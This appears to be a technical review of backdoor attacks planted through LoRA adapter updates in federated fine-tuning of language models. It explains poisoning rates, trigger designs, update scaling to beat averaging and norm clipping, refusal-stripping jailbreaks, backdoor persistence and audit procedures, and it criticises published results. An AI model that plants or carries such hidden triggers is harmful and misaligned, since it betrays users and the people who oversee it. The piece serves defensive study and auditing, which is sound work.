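# Backdoors planted through low-rank adapter updates in federated language model fine-tuning

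## How federated adapter training works and where a backdoor can enter

Federated learning trains one model on data that never leaves its owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for phones, where the most useful training data (typed messages, photographs) is also the data people least want to upload. Organisations such as hospitals or banks can use the same method to adapt a large language model, starting from one pretrained model and fine-tuning it together on records that privacy law makes hard to share. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, estimate that such a project typically has between a few dozen and a few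 hundred institutions as clients, whereas a phone network may have thousands.

Because federated training keeps the data with the clients, the server receives only numerical adapter updates and cannot look up the examples that produced them. A malicious client, which deliberately trains or alters its update to serve its own ends, can exploit this to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase.

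### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current shared parameters to all the clients or to a random selection of them. Each client trains its copy on its private data for a set number of steps, then sends back either the result or the difference between the result and what it received, which carries the same information. The server averages what the clients send, and the next round starts from that average. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind with ten clients, one pass through the local data per round, and 100 rounds.

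The standard averaging rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which comes from McMahan and colleagues:

θ_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) · θ_k

Here θ_k is the set of parameters that client k returns, n_k is its number of training examples, and n is the total across all clients in the round. Clients with 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 examples get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Averaging separately trained networks can ruin them. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values, the result performed poorly. When both networks started from the same values, their average did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect by starting every client in a round from the same shared parameters.

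The weights are worth auditing because each client reports its own n_k, so a malicious client could gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for federated backdoor attacks, prevents this by giving every client equal weight in FedAvg. Some projects also use secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the server see only the combined update. This protects honest clients' privacy from the server, but also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates.

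### What a client sends when it trains an adapter

Full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters of the model, would have every client send back billions of values in every round. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids this by freezing the pretrained model and training a small set of added parameters. The usual choice in federated projects is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*. Take one of the model's weight matrices, W0, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W0 alone and adds to it the product of two narrow matrices:

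W = W0 + (α/r) BA

B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the addition, and dividing by r reduces the need for retuning when the rank changes. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one. Hu and colleagues expected this method to work because they hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task has a low rank. On GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. The rank limits the changes an adapter can express, but experiments are needed to determine how much it limits a backdoor.

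In the federated version only the factors A and B travel between clients and server, and the server applies FedAvg to them, as Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out in *ProtegoFed*. What changes the model's behaviour, though, is the effective update, the scaled product BA, and the product of two averages is not the average of two products. With two clients of equal weight, and leaving the scaling aside, the shared model receives

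¼ (B1A1 + B1A2 + B2A1 + B2A2)

which includes two cross terms that neither client trained. If the clients' A factors have hardly moved apart during the round, this comes close to the plain average of B1A1 and B2A2. If they have drifted, it may not. Anyone who wants to know what a round did to the model has to multiply the averaged factors out.

A worked count shows how small the traffic is. Take the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) lists its dimensions as 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, which is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. Suppose the clients put adapters of rank 32 on the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in each layer's attention mechanism. Each of these is 4,096 by 4,096, so its A and B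 together hold (4,096 + 4,096) × 32 = 262,144 values. For two matrices in each of 32 layers the total is

2 × (4,096 + 4,096) × 32 × 32 = 16,777,216

Chen and colleagues give the same figure of nearly 17 million adapter parameters for this model at rank 32, a quarter of one per cent of the model's more than 6.7 billion parameters. At two bytes per value, the adapter takes up about 34 megabytes and the model about 13 gigabytes. Each client still sends too many numbers in a round for anyone to read, so a check on updates has to use summaries such as an update's length or direction.

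Soft prompts are even smaller. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, which freezes the whole model and trains only a few vectors placed before the input's word embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any real word. The number of trainable values is the embedding size times the prompt length, which comes to 20,480 for an 11-billion-parameter model with a five-token prompt. A federated client that trains a soft prompt sends only those vectors to the server.

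### Scoring a backdoor

An attacker might target a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker wants the model to answer "positive" whenever a review contains the trigger phrase "on a rainy Tuesday", even if the reviewer disliked the film. To do this, the malicious client inserts the phrase into some of its training reviews and labels those reviews positive. The poison rate is the share of a client's training examples that carry both the trigger and the attacker's target answer, so a client that alters 100 of its 1,000 reviews this way has a poison rate of 10 per cent. The other 900 reviews keep their correct labels and train the model to behave normally when the phrase is absent.

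Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target answer. A tester should measure it only on negative reviews, because a model without a backdoor would also label a favourable review containing the trigger phrase "positive". Suppose the tester inserts the phrase into 200 negative reviews and the model calls 180 of them positive, an attack success rate of 90 per cent. The tester then runs the same reviews without the phrase, and the model calls 12 of them positive, a trigger-free rate of 6 per cent. The 84-point difference is the effect of the trigger. Without the second measurement, a high attack success rate could mean that the model is bad at recognising negative reviews.

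Accuracy on clean inputs is a poor way to detect a backdoor. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained a sentiment classifier, without federated learning, to label every film review that mentioned a chosen name as positive. It scored 91 per cent on the ordinary test, the same as the clean model, and 98 per cent on the backdoor task. Checking the inputs for odd strings is also unreliable, because triggers take many forms. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers that range from a single nonsense token to a whole sentence, a particular sentence structure, or a style such as mock-Elizabethan English. Zhao, Hu and Liu got success rates above 90 per cent with the ordinary word "Firstly".

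### How much the attacker controls

Published experiments assume very different attackers, and a defence that stops one may do nothing against another. A weak attacker controls only a client's local data, and the client faithfully runs the prescribed training on a dataset that contains poisoned examples. A still weaker attacker never joins the project and leaves poisoned examples in public datasets or crowdsourced material that honest clients later collect. Zhao, Hu and Liu tested this case by poisoning 10 per cent of the training data and spreading it over the training set. The attack success rate on two 7-billion-parameter models was between 93 and nearly 100 per cent. An auditor looking for a misbehaving client in such a project will find none, because every client is honest.

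An attacker who also controls local training can choose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the mix of poisoned and clean examples in each batch. In the *BackFed* experiments, malicious clients poison 20 of the 64 examples in every batch. The attacker can also change the training objective, for instance by adding a penalty for unusual updates, so that the update carries the backdoor but still resembles those from honest clients.

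The most powerful attacker edits the submitted update directly. A plain average over m clients gives each update a weight of 1/m, which dilutes a change that only one client submits. A client can cancel this dilution by multiplying its update before sending it. Norm clipping, which scales down any update whose length exceeds a limit, is meant to counter this. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) simulated a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. To reach 50 per cent accuracy on the backdoor task, an attacker who could alter the submitted models needed to control 8 participants, while one who could only poison data needed 400.

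In adapter training, the server accepts only adapter values, so none of these attackers can change the frozen model underneath.

### Attacks that need no trigger

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a malicious client may try to remove those refusals for every input, which is a cruder attack than a backdoor. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, simulated 15 clients fine-tuning four open chat models on medical and mathematical questions. Up to five of the clients were malicious. They followed the training protocol and differed from the rest only in their data, which paired harmful questions with compliant answers. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 4 per cent of harmful test prompts. By round 20 the rate had passed 70 per cent in most of the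 LoRA runs. In a shorter run, the malicious clients were active only in the first five rounds, and the raised rate changed little during the ordinary fine-tuning that followed.

The difference matters for testing. Anyone who puts a standard set of harmful prompts to the finished model will find missing refusals, because the failure shows on every such prompt. A backdoor passes that test unless the tester happens to include the trigger. The trigger-free rate separates the two cases, and the results of Chen and colleagues show how. They planted backdoors in Llama 2 with four malicious clients out of ten and plain FedAvg. When the target was a burst of negative sentiment and the trigger a single inserted nonsense word, the model produced it on 71 per cent of prompts with the trigger and on none without. When the target was compliance with harmful requests, the same trigger gave 48 per cent,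 but the rate without it was already 44. A report that printed only the 48 would present a general loss of refusals as a working backdoor. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels of the two measures. The tables make sense only if "w/t" means with the trigger.)

### Where the concern came from

Concern about backdoors in federated learning predates federated language models. In a paper circulated in 2018 and presented in 2020, Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied image classifiers and the next-word predictors used in phone keyboards. Their backdoors made a classifier label cars with a racing stripe as birds, or made a keyboard finish certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. A single malicious participant, selected for a single round, could bring the shared model to 100 per cent accuracy on the backdoor task. The participants, who could number in the millions, sent whole models.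 A project in which a dozen organisations exchange LoRA factors differs in the number of clients, in what they send and often in the number of rounds, so the earlier results need new tests before they can be applied to it.

An auditor of such a project has to find out whether a backdoor takes hold, whether it lasts, and whether it can be detected. To check whether it takes hold, the auditor compares the attack success rate with the trigger-free rate after the server has averaged the malicious updates with honest ones. To check whether it lasts, the auditor needs to know the attack window, the rounds during which malicious clients take part, and the lifespan, the last round at which the attack success rate is still above a stated threshold. Dao and colleagues set that threshold at 50 per cent and count from the end of the attack window. Detection is the hardest to settle because honest clients'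 data is usually non-IID, meaning that the datasets differ in their distribution. A hospital with unusual patients can therefore send an update that looks as odd as an attacker's.

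## Measuring whether a backdoor takes hold after averaging

A backdoor can work perfectly in a malicious client's own copy of the adapter and still fail in the shared model, because the server averages that copy with adapters from clients whose data never contained the trigger. For LoRA adapters, how much this averaging weakens the backdoor follows from the algebra of the two factor matrices.

### How much averaging weakens one client's change

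Let B and A be the shared factors at the start of a round. Client i trains them and returns B + ΔB_i and A + ΔA_i, where ΔB_i and ΔA_i are the changes that its training made. With K clients of equal weight, the product of the server's two averages is

BA + (1/K) (Σ ΔB_i) A + (1/K) B (Σ ΔA_i) + (1/K²) (Σ ΔB_i)(Σ ΔA_i)

Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026) give this expansion in *CFLoRA* for clients of any weight. The two middle terms are first-order because each multiplies a change by a shared factor, and the last term is second-order because it multiplies one change by another.

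If only client m is malicious, averaging the factors shrinks its part of the first-order terms to 1/K of what it trained, and the product of its own two changes, ΔB_m ΔA_m, to 1/K². With ten clients, these are a tenth and a hundredth. If the server instead multiplied each client's factors together before averaging, both parts would shrink to a tenth.

*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) expands whole factors instead of changes, so each client's own product B_i A_i enters the average weighted by the square of that client's share, which is 1 per cent for one of ten equally weighted clients. A malicious client's update still keeps a share of roughly a tenth, because the sum also contains its B multiplied by every honest client's A. All the clients started the round from the same A, so these mixed products are close to what the malicious client trained. The simple count of 1/K is therefore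 a good guide while the clients' factors stay near their common starting point. According to Ma and colleagues, the gap between averaging factors and averaging products may grow with more local training steps and more dissimilar data.

In the first round, B starts at zero, so the term containing the shared B is zero. A client's A cannot change until its B is nonzero. The malicious client's first contribution to the shared model is therefore mostly (1/K) ΔB_m A, which changes only B.

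When several malicious clients use the same trigger and target answer, their changes add together. If m of the K clients make identical changes, averaging keeps m/K of the first-order part and (m/K)² of the second-order part. With three malicious clients out of ten, that is 30 per cent and 9 per cent.

### Why repeated rounds overcome dilution

A malicious client can build up a backdoor over several rounds. The server sends the diluted backdoor back to everyone, so the malicious client starts the next round from a model that is already slightly more likely to give the target answer, and pushes it further in the same direction. Honest clients' updates depend on their own data, and where they differ they partly cancel in the average. They also do little to oppose the backdoor, since no example in honest clients' data contains the trigger and nothing in their training penalises the target answer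 to it. Over T rounds, a push that keeps its direction grows in proportion to T, while random differences between clients accumulate only in proportion to √T.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how fast a backdoor can build up through averaging. Suppose backdoor strength ranges from 0 to 1, one malicious client always returns an adapter of strength 1, and nine honest clients return the strength they received. The shared model has strength 0.1 after one round and (1 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.19 after two. It passes 0.5 in round 7 and 0.9 in round 22.

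Ordinary training may also weaken a backdoor. If each honest client erases half of the backdoor strength it receives, the strength in the shared model levels off at 0.18 with one malicious client in ten and at 0.57 with four in ten. The attack success rate may not rise smoothly with this strength, because a model changes its answer only when the target answer becomes more likely than the ordinary one. The averaged weights can therefore contain a backdoor while the success rate is near zero, and adding one more malicious client can then raise the rate noticeably.

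### The backdoor as a signal

Zhao, Hu and Liu describe the same accumulation as a signal rising out of noise. In their setting some honest clients hold poisoned examples, and the model treats the update of such an affected client as a mixture:

Δ_k ≈ (1 − λ) Δ_task + λ Δ_backdoor + ε

Here λ is the effective contribution of the poisoned data and ε is noise. The backdoor parts of different clients point in nearly the same direction. To estimate that direction in a given round, the experimenter subtracts the average update of the clean clients from the average update of the affected ones, and scales the difference to length one. The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio, or BSNR, then compares the part of the shared model's change that lies along this direction with all the rest of the change:

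BSNR = ‖P‖² / ‖Δ − P‖²

Δ is the change in the shared model over the round, and P is its projection onto the estimated backdoor direction. The ratio is the squared length of P divided by the squared length of the rest of Δ. If Δ has a component of 3 along that direction and 4 at right angles to it, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56.

The ratio passes through three phases. It rises quickly at the start, when the model gets triggered inputs wrong and every affected client's training corrects this "error" in the same way. It peaks while the model is learning the trigger fastest. Then it decays, because a model that already gives the target answer has almost nothing left to learn from poisoned examples, and the affected clients' updates come to resemble those of clean clients. Zhao, Hu and Liu observed all three phases in training. Because updates look most ordinary once the backdoor is in place,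 an auditor can't treat a low ratio late in training as evidence that the model is clean.

The ratio's peak also depends on the share of clients that hold poisoned data. It rises until half of them do, then falls. Zhao, Hu and Liu attribute the fall to the measurement rather than to a weaker backdoor, since with nine of ten clients affected, only one clean client is left as the reference for normal behaviour. With all ten affected, there is no reference and the ratio is undefined, even though a small amount of poisoned data works best in that case.

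Computing the BSNR also requires knowing which clients are affected, so it suits tests in which the auditor has planted the poison. Any two groups of clients will differ somewhat in their average updates, so a BSNR above zero doesn't prove that a backdoor exists. The theory also fits only loosely. Doubling the share of affected clients should double the length of the projection and so roughly quadruple the BSNR, which is a ratio of squared lengths, but Zhao, Hu and Liu predict and report a nearly linear rise.

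### Poisoned data held by honest clients

In the experiments behind this model, Zhao, Hu and Liu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama, to answer general-knowledge questions. Ten clients with similar data trained adapters of rank 4. The poisoned examples taught the models to end their answers with an invitation to click on a link. When 2 per cent of each client's examples were poisoned, the attack success rate passed 70 per cent. At 6 per cent and above, it stayed near 95 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

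The result was very different when only some clients held poisoned data. At a poison rate of 10 per cent in one client out of ten, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 1 per cent, but it exceeded 60 per cent with four affected clients.

If one client in ten poisons 10 per cent of its data, 1 per cent of the whole training set is poisoned, and with four such clients the share is 4 per cent. Two per cent spread across all clients thus did about as well as 4 per cent concentrated in four. If averaging were purely linear, concentration would make no difference. A likely reason it does is that, when every client holds some poison, no client's training wears the backdoor down and the second-order term is not diluted. Zhao, Hu and Liu did not test this explanation, but they found that the poison rate needed for a 60 per cent success rate falls steadily as more clients are affected.

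The success rate also depends on the form of the trigger. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao and colleagues kept the same rank, learning rate and number of rounds, but divided the data among 25 clients, each with a 10 per cent poison rate. Without any defence, a nonsense token had a success rate of 98 per cent on the question-answering dataset WebQA, an inserted sentence 95 per cent, and rewriting the question in the style of the Bible 92 per cent. A composite trigger, which places different words in the instruction and the question, reached only 21 per cent. On two other datasets, where the composite trigger was split between a background passage and the question, it reached 97 and 99 per cent. An auditor who tested only the composite trigger on WebQA would therefore have judged the project fairly safe.

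### Malicious clients with shared and mixed triggers

Clients that deliberately poison their own data have planted backdoors much more successfully in other experiments. *INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) tested attacks without a defence to motivate a detector that compares which adapter values each client changed most. Two of ten clients were malicious, each with a poison rate of 5 per cent, and their trigger was a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film. Within 30 rounds the attack success rate approached 100 per cent, both for Llama-2-7B sorting news articles by topic and for BERT-base, a much smaller and older language model, classifying film reviews. Clean accuracy stayed largely stable.

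Two further runs compared attackers who cooperate with attackers who do not. In each run, three of the ten clients were malicious and the poison rate was 10 per cent. When all three used the same sentence as their trigger, the success rate rose from 16.7 per cent in round 1 to 82.9 per cent by round 5 and nearly 99 per cent by round 9, while clean accuracy stayed around 91 per cent. When one client used the sentence, another a rare word and the third a particular sentence structure, the average success rate over the three triggers was 33.4 per cent in round 10.

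Dogani and colleagues conclude that mixed triggers dilute one another, but their comparison supports a narrower claim because it changes both the number of triggers and the number of clients behind each one. In the mixed run, each trigger had one client instead of three, so the first-order part of its signal survived at 10 per cent instead of 30. A run with one malicious client and one trigger would show whether the other two triggers weakened it further. The average success rate also conceals the outcome that matters most to an auditor, since it would be 33.3 per cent whether one trigger always worked and the other two never did, or each worked a third of the time. Evaluations should report each trigger's rate separately.

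The 16.7 per cent in round 1 comes without a trigger-free rate, so some of it may be ordinary classification error.

### Why the two sets of results differ so much

If clients hold equal amounts of data, two clients at a 5 per cent poison rate and one client at 10 per cent both poison about 1 per cent of the training data. At that level, Dogani and colleagues' backdoor almost always worked, while Zhao, Hu and Liu's almost never did. Their training settings differed greatly.

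| | Zhao, Hu and Liu | Dogani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | answering open questions | choosing a news topic or a sentiment |
| Target answer | a fixed phrase added to the answer | one of the task's own labels |
| Trigger | a common word or nonsense token | a whole sentence |
| Models | Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, BERT-base |
| Rank | 4 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0002 (Llama), 0.0001 (BERT) |
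| Local passes per round | 1 | 3 |
| Rounds | 100 | up to 30 |
| Success with about 1% of all data poisoned | below 1% | near 100% |

The learning rate and the number of local passes are the most obvious possible causes. In the runs of Dogani and colleagues, Llama clients took steps ten times as large and went over their data three times per round, so each client moved much further from the shared factors before the server averaged. A tenfold increase in both ΔB and ΔA makes the first-order terms ten times larger and the second-order term a hundred times larger. With larger local changes, a malicious client can also nearly complete a backdoor within a single round, as in the simplified calculation above, where dilution lasts only a few rounds.

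The task probably contributes to the difference in results. A news classifier has four possible answers and already gives the target answer for some articles, so the attacker only has to make it choose that answer when a conspicuous sentence appears. The question-answering models had to learn to produce a phrase they would otherwise never write. The ranks differed only slightly, and both groups used Llama-2-7B, so the model can't be the main cause.

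None of this is demonstrated, because neither group varied these settings one at a time against a fixed attack. No published success rate therefore transfers to a project with different settings. The result of below 1 per cent is not evidence that a project with a learning rate of 0.0002 and several local passes is safe.

### High success rates that the trigger did not cause

In *FedGraph*, which proposes a detector based on similarities between clients, Chen and colleagues report undefended runs that show how a success rate can be misleading. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with ten clients, all of which took part in every round. Up to four clients were malicious. These clients poisoned half of their data and multiplied their updates by 1.2 before sending them. The adapters had rank 32 and the learning rate was 0.0002. The main text reports 20 rounds, but the appendix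 reports 10.

Each run used one of five triggering schemes, ranging from a single inserted nonsense word to several words that had to appear together. The results for Llama under plain FedAvg were as follows, in per cent.

| Target behaviour | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 40–47 | 43–57 |
| Insulting, negative replies | 0–3 | 44–92 |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0–1 | 40–91 |
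| Wrong sentiment label | 37–51 | 67–74 |

The negative replies and the refusals are clear backdoors, because the behaviour is almost absent without the trigger. The evidence is weaker for compliance with harmful requests, which the nonsense word raised only from 44 to 48 per cent. Chen and colleagues tested on 100 prompts, so the difference between two rates near one half has a standard error of about 7 points, and a 4-point gap is indistinguishable from no effect. Detecting a real gap of that size with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level would take about 2,400 prompts per condition, if the two sets of answers were independent. The largest gap among the five schemes, from 45 to 57 per cent, is less than twice the standard error. On Mistral, compliance was lower with each of the five triggers than without it, the opposite of what an attacker would intend. Chen and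 colleagues sensibly suggest that the attack teaches a general willingness to comply that isn't tied to particular words.

The results for wrong sentiment labels lie in between. The trigger had a real effect, adding 22 to 30 points, but the trigger-free rate was close to one half, which suggests that the test included reviews for which the target label was correct. Reporting only the 74 per cent would make the backdoor look more than twice as strong as it was.

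The undefended model was also badly damaged. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was about 256,000, while uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, would score 32,000. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0095. A model this damaged may fail to refuse a harmful request because it no longer writes coherent replies. Chen and colleagues compare text quality under four aggregation rules but give no scores for a run without attackers, so the comparison can't show whether the attack or the training settings did the damage. Even with their detector switched on, the BLEU score was only 0.013.

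The number of answers scored also varies. Some of the published rates, such as 3.75 and 7.35 per cent, are impossible with 100 prompts. They match 3 out of 80 and 5 out of 68, which implies that some answers were not counted. If these unscorable answers are mostly broken ones, leaving them out inflates the success rate.

In Chen and colleagues' table, attacks generally succeeded less often when data was more uneven across clients, although the paper says that uneven data substantially strengthens attacks. Under FedAvg, the average success rate was 56 per cent with the most uneven data, 62 and 68 per cent at two milder settings, 73 per cent when the data was almost evenly spread, and 66 per cent when it was fully even. The last two settings are nearly identical, so the 7-point difference between them gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. Most of the apparent trend comes from one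 attack, which uses one of three triggers, chosen at random for each poisoned example. Its success rate fell from above 50 per cent to 6 per cent as the data became more uneven, while the rates for the other four attacks changed much less.

Repeated runs would have helped elsewhere in the same paper. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients, and on average the attacks grew stronger, from about 10 per cent success with one client to 16 with two and 38 with three. But for the trigger phrase "Discussing OpenAI" the success rate was 0 with one malicious client, 36 per cent with two and 3.75 per cent with three, and it reached 81 per cent in the main experiment with four. Adding an attacker should not remove a backdoor. A set of 100 prompts can't produce a swing from 36 to under 4 per cent by chance either, so the variation must come from training or from the way the answers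 were scored. The averages for different poison rates are more regular: 28 per cent success when malicious clients poisoned a fifth of their data, and 75 per cent when they poisoned four fifths. (The prose gives the lower figure as 38.33, but the five results in the table average 28.33.)

### A procedure for the measurement

The auditor first does a clean federated run, using the project's own clients, adapter settings and number of rounds but no poison, to see how ordinary training affects accuracy, text quality and refusals. The auditor then repeats the run with a harmless backdoor, such as a trigger that makes the model add a fixed phrase, and states the number of poisoned clients and the poison rate. The backdoored run is worth doing twice, once with the poison concentrated in one or two clients and once with the same amount spread over all of them.

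Measuring the backdoor requires running the same test prompts, with and without the trigger, on both the clean model and the attacked one. Suppose the attacked model gives the target answer to 62 per cent of triggered prompts and 9 per cent of trigger-free ones, while the clean model gives it to 11 and 8 per cent respectively. The trigger raises the rate by 53 points in the attacked model and by 3 points in the clean one, so the backdoor accounts for 50 points. The test set should contain only prompts whose correct answer differs from the target, and every prompt should stay in the denominator, including those that produce empty or garbled replies. For a rate near one half, the margin of error is about 10 points either way with 100 prompts and about 5 with 400.

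The auditor records these rates after every round, because a single measurement at the end of training doesn't show how the backdoor developed. In the shared-trigger run of Dogani and colleagues, the success rate was 17 per cent after round 1 and 83 per cent after round 5. The auditor tests the model the server has just produced, with the averaged factors multiplied together, because a malicious client's own adapter can score 100 per cent whether or not the backdoor survives averaging. Testing the shared model also works under secure aggregation. The record should mark the attack window, because a success rate measured while the poisoned clients are still training is weak evidence of what remains after they leave.

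Finally, the auditor must repeat the whole experiment several times with different random seeds, which change the starting values of A, the order of the training examples and, where possible, the division of data among clients. The auditor should report each run as well as the average, since an average of 40 per cent could come from five partly effective backdoors or from two fully effective ones and three failures. Even five failures in five runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a backdoor that takes hold in up to 45 per cent of runs.

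## Measuring how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves

Once malicious clients drop out or the project excludes them, every update comes from honest data, and ordinary training may slowly overwrite the backdoor. The speed of this matters to anyone who plans to use the finished model for months. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed nineteen studies of backdoor attacks by cooperating clients, and twelve reported no attacker-free rounds. Lian and colleagues call success during poisoning "exposure" and the success that remains afterwards "persistence".

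### Defining the lifespan

A lifespan depends on its threshold, because a backdoor usually fades gradually, and on the round from which the count starts. Counted from the end of the attack window, the lifespan at a threshold γ is

L(γ) = max{t : ASR(t) > γ} − t_end

where ASR(t) is the shared model's attack success rate after round t, and t_end is the last round of the window. If the window runs from round 50 to round 80 and the success rate is last above 50 per cent after round 200, the 50 per cent lifespan is 120 rounds.

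*Chameleon* (2023), a study of durable backdoors in image models, counts from the end of poisoning, as do Dao and colleagues. *SDBA* (2024), which covers language tasks, counts from the first attack round and would report 150 rounds for the same model. The two figures differ by the length of the attack window, so counting from the start makes a backdoor with a longer window look more durable even if it fades at the same speed.

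The choice of threshold can matter just as much when measuring how long a backdoor lasts. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of crimes in surveillance video across four clients, one of which taught it to ignore incidents filmed in poor light. When that client poisoned only some rounds, the backdoor's success rate peaked at 57 per cent on average, barely above the usual 50 per cent threshold, but stayed above 25 per cent for an average of 336 rounds after the attack. Continuous poisoning reached a higher average peak of 77 per cent, but its effect faded faster. In one matched pair of settings, the success rate took 53 rounds to fall below 25 per cent for good, compared with 250 for the occasional attack. The peak is therefore a poor guide to the lifespan. A 25 per cent threshold is meaningful only if a clean model misses far fewer than 25 per cent of such incidents,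 so an auditor should set the threshold well above the clean model's miss rate.

An experiment can also end before the backdoor fades. Dao and colleagues trained for 300 clean rounds after the attack and give several of their attacks a lifespan of 299. Those backdoors outlasted the test, so their lifespans are better reported as "at least 299". The success rate may also dip below the threshold and recover, so the first and last crossings can be far apart. Lian and colleagues avoid both problems by also reporting the success rate 25, 50 and 100 rounds after the attack window.

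### How many poisoned rounds fit into a window

In many projects the server draws a random subset of clients for each round, so malicious clients take part in only some rounds of the window. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 per round. The chance that a round contains none of the five is

C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 0.58

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. The other 42 per cent of rounds contain at least one malicious client. A 30-round window thus holds 12 or 13 poisoned rounds on average, and a 200-round window about 83. The count for the short window varies a good deal by chance, and in about 97 runs out of 100 it lies between 7 and 18. Two runs meant to compare adapter ranks may therefore also differ in how much poison reached the server, unless the experimenter fixes the sampling sequence, as Lian and colleagues did.

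Attack windows from different papers are hard to compare because windows of the same length can contain different numbers of malicious updates. Dao and colleagues made 10 of 100 clients malicious for 300 rounds, which gives about 200 poisoned rounds. If ten organisations all take part in every round, a single malicious member poisons every round of a 30-round window. A report should give the number of malicious updates that entered the average as well as the length of the window.

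### Rank and lifespan in a 1,500-round experiment

Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025), in *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, were the first to study how LoRA changes the persistence of federated backdoors. They fine-tuned a vision transformer with 85.9 million pretrained parameters to sort satellite photographs into ten types of land use, comparing full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 32, 8 and 2. The server drew ten of 100 clients per round. Each made two passes over its data, and the server applied norm clipping to every update before averaging. Five clients were malicious and poisoned 25 per cent of their data, or about 1.25 per cent of all the training data. In the plain version of the attack, the trigger was a small red square in the corner of the image. The malicious clients left at the end of the attack window, and training continued to round 1,500.

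With a 30-round window, a low rank looked like a defence. Clean accuracy was around 97 per cent in every version, but the plain attack's success rate at the end of the window was 92 per cent at rank 32, 87 per cent at rank 8 and 83 per cent at rank 2. The differences in lifespan were much larger. For one of the stronger attacks, the 60 per cent lifespan fell from 400 rounds at rank 32 to 90 at rank 8. Lifespan under full fine-tuning did not fit this pattern and varied widely between attacks.

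The short window had cut the attack off before it was complete. When Vuillod and colleagues let the malicious clients stay, the plain attack needed 29 rounds to reach 95 per cent success under full fine-tuning, 30 at rank 32, 32 at rank 8 and 53 at rank 2. The model reached 95 per cent clean accuracy in 6 to 12 rounds, but the attack success rate did not begin to rise until about round 15. A project that stops training as soon as its accuracy is good enough may finish before the backdoor takes hold, if its model also learns the ordinary task first.

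Small differences in success at the end of the window came with large differences in how long the backdoor lasted. Under full fine-tuning, windows of 40, 70 and 100 rounds ended with success rates of 93.5, 99.1 and 99.8 per cent. The 60 per cent lifespan was more than three times as long after the 100-round window as after the 40-round one.

Vuillod and colleagues then repeated the comparison of ranks with a 200-round window, long enough for the plain attack to succeed fully at every rank. The order reversed. They also ran the plain attack on two other image datasets, CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and GTSRB (traffic signs), with these 60 per cent lifespans, in rounds:

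| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSat (satellite) | 330 | 767 | 960 | over 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 200 | 203 | 230 |
| GTSRB | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |

(The main text gives 760 and 970 for the two middle EuroSat figures.) The backdoor faded soonest under full fine-tuning on all three datasets, and it lasted longest with rank 2. It lasted much longer with any adapter than with full fine-tuning on every dataset, but the three ranks hardly differed on CIFAR-10.

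The table seems to count rounds in two different ways. The paper's formula counts from round 0, and the "over 1,500" figure must too, since only 1,300 rounds followed the attack window. The 90 rounds for CIFAR-10 must start at the end of the window, because malicious clients were still training at round 90. If the EuroSat figures do count from round 0, the backdoor lasted 130 rounds after the attackers left under full fine-tuning and about 570 at rank 32. The order of the ranks stays the same, but the ratio between those two lifespans rises from 2.3 to more than 4.

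When Vuillod and colleagues also added LoRA to the transformer's feed-forward layers, the backdoor's lifespan became shorter and closer to that under full fine-tuning. This change made the number of trainable values about six times larger. They saw the same effect of rank in a second image architecture, the Swin transformer.

### Why a slow learner is also slow to forget

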